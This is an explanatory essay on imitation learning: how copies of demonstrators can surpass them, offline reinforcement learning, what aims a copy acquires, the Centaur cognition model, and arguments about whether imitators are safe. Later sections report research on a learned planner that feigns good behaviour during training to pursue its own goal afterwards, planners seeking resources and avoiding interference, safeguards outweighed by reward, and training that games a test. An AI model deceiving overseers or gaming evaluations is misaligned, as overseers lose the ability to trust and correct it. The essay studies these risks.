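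To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers compared the low-temperature moves in 100 games with moves drawn at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves gave a chance of winning that was 2.15 percentage points higher on average, and over 5 points higher in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways, so a vote removes the blunders and leaves most other moves much the same.

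The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its data was less varied, and found that in common positions the players' choices became more alike as the rating limit rose. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related point that there are many more ways to be mediocre at a task than to be excellent. Alternatively, since both successful networks stopped at about 1,500, that may be as well as a network of this size can play from the text of the moves.

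### When the demonstrators share their mistakes

A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If the three players all learned from the same faulty book and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each player alone.

Voting can even lower accuracy when the same positions are hard for everyone. Suppose each player is right with probability 0.9 in half of all positions and 0.3 in the other half, which still averages 0.6. A majority of three is right 97.2% of the time in the easy positions but only 21.6% in the hard ones, for an average of 59.4%. A very large group would be right in all the easy positions and none of the hard ones, or 50% overall.

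*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested these conditions with simulated writers and a large set of invented facts. In one experiment, each of 100 writers knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The writers' wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the right answer was usually the most common.

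#### Learning from specialists

Shared misconceptions do less harm if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about chemistry 30% of the time, and a chemist the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law, that text is right

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%

of the time, and the same holds for chemistry if the chemist wrote 90% of that. A network that reproduces these probabilities beats both writers without any vote. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally on every subject.

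Abreu and colleagues simulated specialists who each knew 10%, or even 1%, of the facts. Given enough specialists, a model trained on their writing became almost perfectly accurate. Its accuracy fell as the specialists wrote more about subjects they did not know.

A model can also combine facts that no single writer knew together. For example, one writer might know where a person works, and another might know which city that employer is in. Abreu and colleagues tested models on questions that required combining two such facts, after showing them 80,000 examples in which one writer knew both. The models answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. When they wrote out the intermediate fact first, they answered over 60% correctly. These experiments used artificial writers and fixed sentence patterns, so they show that such gains are possible but not how large they are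 in ordinary text.

### Choosing which demonstrations to copy

If each recorded run has a score, an engineer can clone only the best ones. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a bound that shows the trade-off. For a task whose total reward is at most 1, the clone's shortfall from the best possible policy is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

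(C − 1) × T / 2 + S × T / N

where T is the horizon, S is the number of possible situations and N is the number of recorded steps. C measures how poorly the recording covers what the best policy would do, and equals 1 if the best policy made the recording. The first term is the damage from copying poor demonstrations, which more data of the same quality cannot reduce. The second comes from situations missing from the recording. Keeping only the best tenth of the runs can lower C, but it makes the second term ten times as large. If the demonstrations were already excellent, filtering only wastes data.

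A score for a whole run also does not show which parts of it were good. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) therefore trains a network to estimate the value of each situation, meaning how well things are likely to turn out from there. It uses these estimates to select from 240 hours of robot demonstrations of mixed quality and to filter more than 3,000 of the robot's own attempts. The robot learned better from both when the estimates were reliable. *ROVE* (2026) trains a similar network on robot attempts, human takeovers and videos of people.

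Some methods need no scores. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two: training several networks and combining their outputs, and giving each training example its own weight. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) looks for a simple policy that could explain a person's inconsistent actions. Its advantage over other methods grew as the demonstrations became noisier, but simplifying the policy too much made the robot perform worse, just as too much pruning made the autopilots fail.

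### Learning from logged rewards

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same recordings as cloning, plus a reward for each step, and does not let the network practise. Its main advantage is joining the good parts of different runs. Suppose one recorded run goes from A to B and then turns left into a dead end, while another goes from C to B and then turns right to the goal. A clone that starts at A reaches B and then turns left or right with equal probability, so it reaches the goal half the time. Filtering keeps only the successful run, which has no example of what to do at A.

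Offline reinforcement learning calculates a value for each recorded action:

value = reward − penalty + value of the best action in the next situation

If the next situation is uncertain, the last term is an average over the possibilities. If we ignore the penalty, turning right at B is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0. Going from A to B is therefore also worth 1, and the policy travels from A to the goal, although nobody in the recording did.

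The penalty is larger for actions with few recorded examples, because their estimates are unreliable. Suppose one action succeeded in its only trial and another succeeded in 90 of 100. The first has the higher success rate, 1.0 compared with 0.9. Subtracting a penalty of 1/√n for n trials lowers the first to 0 and the second to 0.8.

#### When does it beat cloning?

Kumar and colleagues proved that offline reinforcement learning has no general advantage over behavioural cloning when the recording comes from a perfect demonstrator and nothing more is known about the task. Both methods then fail in situations that the recording leaves out. But rewards can help if only a few moments are critical. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take many routes to a narrow doorway. Offline reinforcement learning can learn from the rewards that most routes are equally good, whereas a clone is trained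 to reproduce the demonstrator's exact choices. Rewards can also help if the task starts from different positions than in the recording.

The advantage over cloning may be largest with noisy demonstrations, because they show what happens after mistakes. If such recordings cover the situations that matter, the upper bound on the shortfall grows with √T, whereas the bound for cloning the same number of steps from an expert grows with T.

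Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks with drawers and objects, using a scripted program as the demonstrator. The noisy recordings included failed attempts and were as large as the expert ones. The table shows success rates:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data, untuned | Offline RL, expert data, tuned | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
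| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Without careful tuning, offline reinforcement learning was often no better than cloning. Its results were also weaker with human demonstrations. In four tasks for a simulated hand, tuned offline reinforcement learning did better than cloning at hammering (78% to 71%) and worse at opening a door (79% to 86%). The two methods were about equal at turning a pen, and neither ever moved an object to a target. These comparisons cover only the two learning methods, so outperforming the clone does not show that the network outperformed the demonstrator.

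The robotics paper *MAC-v2* (2026) calls cloning a strong baseline that is hard to improve on with offline reinforcement learning when the data is near-expert. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that learning from logged rewards suits large datasets of uneven quality, but robotics engineers often find it easier to collect successful demonstrations.

### Skills that nobody recorded

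None of these methods can reliably supply an action that no demonstrator tried. A vote chooses among the moves that players made, and offline reinforcement learning is designed to avoid actions with little or no data. Zhang and colleagues stress that their chess networks only removed errors, which is no evidence that copying can produce solutions beyond those of human experts. Abreu and colleagues also leave out the discovery of new skills. A model can combine known facts into new answers, but if every writer is wrong about one of those facts, it cannot detect the error from their texts.

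A network can learn from practice what the recording doesn't show. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combined imitation with exploration in the Atari game BeamRider. The demonstrator averaged 1,918 points, and the network reached 11,453. When the researchers replaced half of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, the network still reached 10,735. Because the worse demonstrations lowered its score so little, most of the network's skill probably came from playing the game rather than from copying.

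## Does copying behaviour also copy the aims behind it?

A recording shows what the demonstrator did but usually not what they were trying to achieve. Suppose a person walks out of 100 buildings, and in every one a green sign hangs over the exit. A policy that heads for the exit and a policy that heads for the nearest green sign would both have zero loss on the training data and on held-out demonstrations, and recording more buildings of this kind would not distinguish them. They act differently only where a green sign hangs somewhere else, such as over a cupboard.

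Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which explanation is right. It also affects inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from the recorded behaviour. Behavioural cloning does not have to infer a reward, but the trained network still has to go somewhere when it reaches the misplaced sign, and the recording does not determine where. Recorded exceptions would help, but if one building in 100 has a misplaced sign, a recording of 100 buildings has a 37% chance of including none (0.99¹⁰⁰).

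A policy can also fit the recordings without having any aim, for example by storing which way to turn at each corner. Bain and Sammut wrote that the flight-simulator clones had "no representation of goals". The clones' rules gave the position of the stick but not the purpose of the movement, so in a new situation a clone could not search for another way to achieve that purpose and could fail completely.

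One remedy, by a researcher called Stirling, is to get the goals by asking the expert. The expert rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each quantity that matters. In one example, the ratings for quantity X are 0.8 for control A, 0.4 for control D and 0.1 for control F. The resulting controller corrects X with A, switches to D if A breaks, and uses F if both break. A clone of an operator who only ever used A would have no example of what to do without it. This suggests testing whether a policy has an aim by checking whether it still brings about the same result when its usual actions no longer work.

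### A virtual rat and a real brain

Researchers can also compare the internal activity of a copy with that of its demonstrator. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) did this with rats in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*. They filmed freely moving rats for 607 hours while electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex and part of the striatum, two brain areas involved in movement. Software tracked 23 points on each rat's body and fitted a simulated skeleton to them. A neural network then learned to move the skeleton in a physics simulator by setting the turning force at 38 joints, 50 times a second.

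Cameras record positions but not forces, so there were no recorded actions to clone. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the rat's movements. The network learned from 847 five-second clips and could also reproduce movements outside its training data. The simulated body's position gradually drifted away from the real rat's, so the simulation reset it whenever the gap became too large.

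Aldarondo and colleagues then tried to predict when each neuron would fire. They used either measurements of the rat's movement, such as its posture and speed, or the network's internal activity while it imitated the same movement. The network's activity predicted firing better in both the striatum and the motor cortex. Networks that imitated the rats more accurately also had more brain-like activity. The researchers later found that a software bug had excluded many neurons. Their *Author Correction* (2025) repeated the analysis with 2,654 neurons from the striatum and 1,177 from the motor cortex, and the conclusions did not change.

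The similarity probably arises because the rat and the network both have to find the forces that will move a particular body into a particular posture. When the researchers changed the simulated body's weight or head size, the network often imitated less well and its activity often predicted the neurons less well.

But the network's input included the rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds, so the network had to learn how to produce those movements but not how to choose them. The study is good evidence that imitation can reproduce something of how an animal controls its body, but it is not evidence about whether imitation would also reproduce a rat's reason for crossing the arena.

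### Centaur, a copy of people in experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model trained to clone people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. They computed the loss only on the choices.

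On people left out of training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments it had not trained on, including a version of a familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships and an experiment on logical reasoning.

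Binz and colleagues also used the internal activity of Centaur and Llama to predict brain scans of 94 people doing a decision task. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second test, with scans of people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was only about 0.007 higher.

#### What the critics found

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, 2025) let Centaur make its own choices and respond to the results, which amounts to a rollout. In one task, option 1 gives a reward 80% of the time and option 2 gives one 20% of the time, and the odds swap after 50 choices. A model that only repeats the last choice predicts people well in this task, but it never switches options when it makes its own choices, like the driving network that never leaves a red light.

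Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but it switched options less reliably when making its own choices, and in some runs it never switched. A simple learning rule, rather than people, generated the data for this comparison. In a card-sorting test absent from its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

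The two groups disagree about a third task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better option as the task went on, and found that it did not reproduce the human pattern. Evidently, a copy can match people on one measure of their behaviour but not another.

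*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur still beat the psychologists' models when its input contained only the person's earlier choices and not the task. When the researchers removed the earlier choices instead, Centaur did worse than those models on some tasks. Much of its accuracy therefore seems to come from patterns in a person's sequence of choices rather than from what the person was trying to do.

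Centaur also lacks limits that shape human behaviour. In a news story for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reports that critics found it could recall far too many digits for a human and respond with superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment because it has none of the basic constraints of a human mind. For example, a network that has learned to predict forgetting may give the same answers as a person who forgets the start of a long list, until someone changes the list in a way the training data does not cover.

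Frongia, Salis and Lieto (2026) argue that human-level performance is not evidence of human-like computation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method could fit any behaviour, including behaviour that no human produced. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted a person's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. This shows that the finished model is specific to people, but a network fine-tuned on the artificial player's choices might have shown the opposite pattern. The brain scans are better evidence of some internal similarity, but a correlation with brain activity does not identify an aim.

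### Would a copy of a person be safe?

Some researchers see imitation as a safer way to build capable AI than reinforcement learning, because a system that maximises a reward may find harmful ways to do so that no person would consider. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore imitate people very poorly, whereas training makes an imitator harder to tell apart from people.

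This argument is strongest for situations that resemble those in the recordings. Nobody has ever been able to take control of everyone else, so no recording shows what people would do with that ability. A copy with roughly human abilities would not have it either. But a copy can outperform its demonstrators, and the further its abilities exceed theirs, the less we can learn from the recordings about how it would use those abilities.

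Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They consider reinforcement learning over long periods a serious danger, and most leading language models are trained with reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for departing from the original predictive model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, an uncertain predictor has to give many actions some probability. If it gives a harmful action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for taking that action is only log 1,000, or about 6.9, which a large enough reward would outweigh. If the predictor gave zero probability to an action that a person would never take, the penalty would be infinite.

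#### Copying a planner without its limits

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that imitation could produce a dangerous planner. People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible network that learns to reproduce those decisions should end up with something close to a planning process. But that process will not exactly match the person's. If the person plans only a limited time ahead, for instance, the network might learn to plan without that limit.

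Suppose a person who plans a week ahead can choose between a job that pays 10 at once and one that pays 1 a day. The second pays only 7 over the week, so the person takes the first. A planner with no time limit takes the second if it lasts more than ten days. If every job in the recordings ends within a week, both planners make the same choices throughout the recordings, as the exit-seeker and the sign-follower do.

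The worry is that a planner with no time limit would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference, because both are useful for almost any goal over a long enough period. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, because the errors might be harmless and engineers might be able to choose networks that cannot plan this way.

Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody has ever pursued a goal by first securing control of the world, so the recordings do distinguish human planning from unlimited planning. Unlimited planning might describe a few recorded situations well, but the network has to fit all of them, and "act like a person, except in these cases" is a more complicated rule than "act like a person". If a small change to the network would make it fit the data better, training should find that change.

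In a large collection of human text, people constantly stop early, lose interest and leave opportunities unused, which a planner pursuing a goal without limit would not do. A narrow set of recordings, such as 200 demonstrations of one factory task, might not show any of this behaviour. But a network trained only on that task would also have much less opportunity to learn general planning.

#### A robot that imitates by failing

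Christiano's *Against mimicry* says the main safety advantage of a system that imitates a person is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but argues that this fails to hold when the system and the person have different abilities.

In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, while the pile collapses in the other 5% of attempts. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over exactly as a person would. Because the person never stacks that slowly, by many measures of similarity the robot imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time.

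The reverse KL divergence, which on-policy distillation uses to compare a student with its teacher, shows why. If the robot always fails, its divergence from the person is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If it ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person has zero probability of doing so.

The engineer wants the robot to succeed slowly, but none of the recordings show a slow success. To train the robot to favour one, the engineer needs some measure of what the person was trying to do. Christiano suggests inferring a reward, or having a person rate how well each attempt reproduces the intended behaviour. Both methods train the robot to maximise a score, which imitation was meant to avoid. The example shows that a machine that cannot match a person exactly must make some kind of error, and that the kind depends on the loss function. It does not show that imitators are catastrophic,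 since a robot that drops blocks poses little danger.

### A learner that asks when its hypotheses disagree

If several aims fit the recordings, a learner could keep them all as candidates and ask the demonstrator what to do when those aims would lead to different actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee.

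The learner starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies, each with a weight for how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It keeps every policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and α = 0.1, it keeps the top two and drops the third, which would need a weight of at least 0.1.

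For each action, the learner uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining policies gives it. These lowest values usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the demonstrator with the probability left over. At a junction with a misplaced green sign, the calculation might be:

| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that heads for the exit | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Policy that follows green signs | 0.2 | 0.8 |
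| Learner acts by itself | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The learner acts by itself with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.7. Where the sign hangs over the exit, both policies give the same probabilities, so it does not need to ask. The learner therefore does not have to know which aim is right until the two aims lead to different behaviour.

#### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose the demonstrator's true policy is among those the learner considers plausible. Then the learner never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When the learner asks for help, the demonstrator chooses the action. If θ is the probability of asking, the probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if the demonstrator made every choice. In the example, if the person is heading for the exit, the probability of turning right rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1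 = 0.17. An action the demonstrator would never take still has a probability of zero.

These factors multiply over a run, so the guarantee also requires the learner to ask less and less often. Cohen and colleagues proved that the sum of θ³ over all future steps is, on average, at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of actions and w is the true policy's starting weight. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero. They also proved that the true policy stays in the set the learner takes seriously throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α therefore makes the learner safer but allows it to ask more.

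The last theorem combines these results. As long as the true policy stays in the set, any event that is unlikely enough when the demonstrator is in charge is also unlikely when the learner is. Unlike most theory of imitation, this does not assume that the task restarts after a failure, so it would apply to driving a car that can't be replaced after a crash.

However, the bounds are very loose. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the last theorem gives a guarantee for a run of 1,000 steps only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−800,000), so it covers only things that the demonstrator would practically never do.

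The algorithm did much better in a small simulation. An assistant chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The learner considered 531,441 possible demonstrator policies. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a restaurant, it queried the demonstrator an average of about 487 times. No client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the policies had started with equal weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ would have been about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

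#### The assumptions

The learner's list must include the true policy. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person in some way. If the list contained only sign-followers, they would all agree at the misplaced sign, so the learner would walk into the cupboard without asking.

The engineer also has to set α well below w without knowing w, and the paper gives no general advice on estimating w. The last theorem assumes that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. The demonstrator must also stay available, because the learner never completely stops asking.

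Nobody can list every policy as complex as a large neural network, but a rough substitute is to train several networks on the same recordings and check when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and colleagues in which this made an imitator more robust. But networks with the same structure and training data may all learn to follow the sign, in which case their agreement means little.

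### Could a network imitate for a purpose of its own?

Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) raises a more extreme form of underdetermination. Training might produce a network that contains a planner with a goal of its own. If the planner understood that training changes the weights of networks that perform badly, it would have a reason to perform well until training ended and then pursue its own goal. During training, the network would behave the same as one that simply did the task.

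Cohen and Hutter object that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, and that the argument is weaker for imitation. To behave in this way, the planner would need to represent itself as part of a computer on Earth whose outputs affect its own future weights and later the outside world. Predicting what a person will do next requires a good model of people, but not a model of how the prediction affects the world. A planner that arose because it improved predictions could disregard anything that happens after each prediction.

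They also doubt that such a planner would survive training. To imitate people well, the network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the planner would only accept that prediction, and a constant "yes" would work equally well. Training should therefore repurpose the planner's weights for something more useful.

This second objection is less certain. If part of the network doesn't affect the loss, the slope for its weights is close to zero, and gradient descent may leave them unchanged. The objection holds only if those weights could reduce the loss by doing something else. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this argument depends on the network's structure and is not conclusive. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this kind of deception could happen, not that it was likely.

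In the same paper, Cohen and Hutter answer two arguments that apply directly to language models. Yudkowsky has argued that a model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that a model can work out a plan inside a simulation without carrying it out, just as it can calculate which emails a character would send without sending any. This is less reassuring when software sends the model's text from a real email account, though the emails would still be ones the model predicted a person would write.

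Branwen imagines a model that comes to treat its own text as a story about an AI taking over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could describe such a takeover but would not know how to achieve one, so neither would a faithful imitation of the author. Their reply covers only complete takeover, and a character in a story could still do smaller kinds of harm that human authors know how to describe.

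### What language models pick up from their training text

A language model can pick up preferences from training text even when nobody can see them in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, without that instruction, on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than it had before. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

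A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its answer about numbers is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Both weights start at 0. The teacher has a = 1 and b = 0, so both outputs are 1. A student with the same starting weights trains only on the teacher's number answer. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach 0.5, which gives the right number and also a liking for owls of 0.5. If the liking for owls were a − b instead, the same training would leave it at 0.

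Many settings of the student's weights would have fit the numbers, and its starting point determined which one it reached. In this case, underdetermination caused a trait of the teacher to be copied rather than lost. Developers who fine-tune one model on another's text therefore can't find out what the student will learn just by reading the text.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's older Claude models to behave well. Training on examples that closely resembled a test raised the score on that test, but separate audits found no similar improvement. Training on examples in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

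Reasons may work better because they rule out more policies. A person who says "I am going this way because it leads outside" is telling us that they are aiming for the exit rather than the sign, even if both are in the same place. But a written reason is also recorded behaviour, so a network can learn to produce it without acting on it. The fictional dilemmas are useful evidence because they tested what the model did rather than how well it could explain itself.

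The improvement may also apply to fewer situations than it appears to. In a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in limited contexts.
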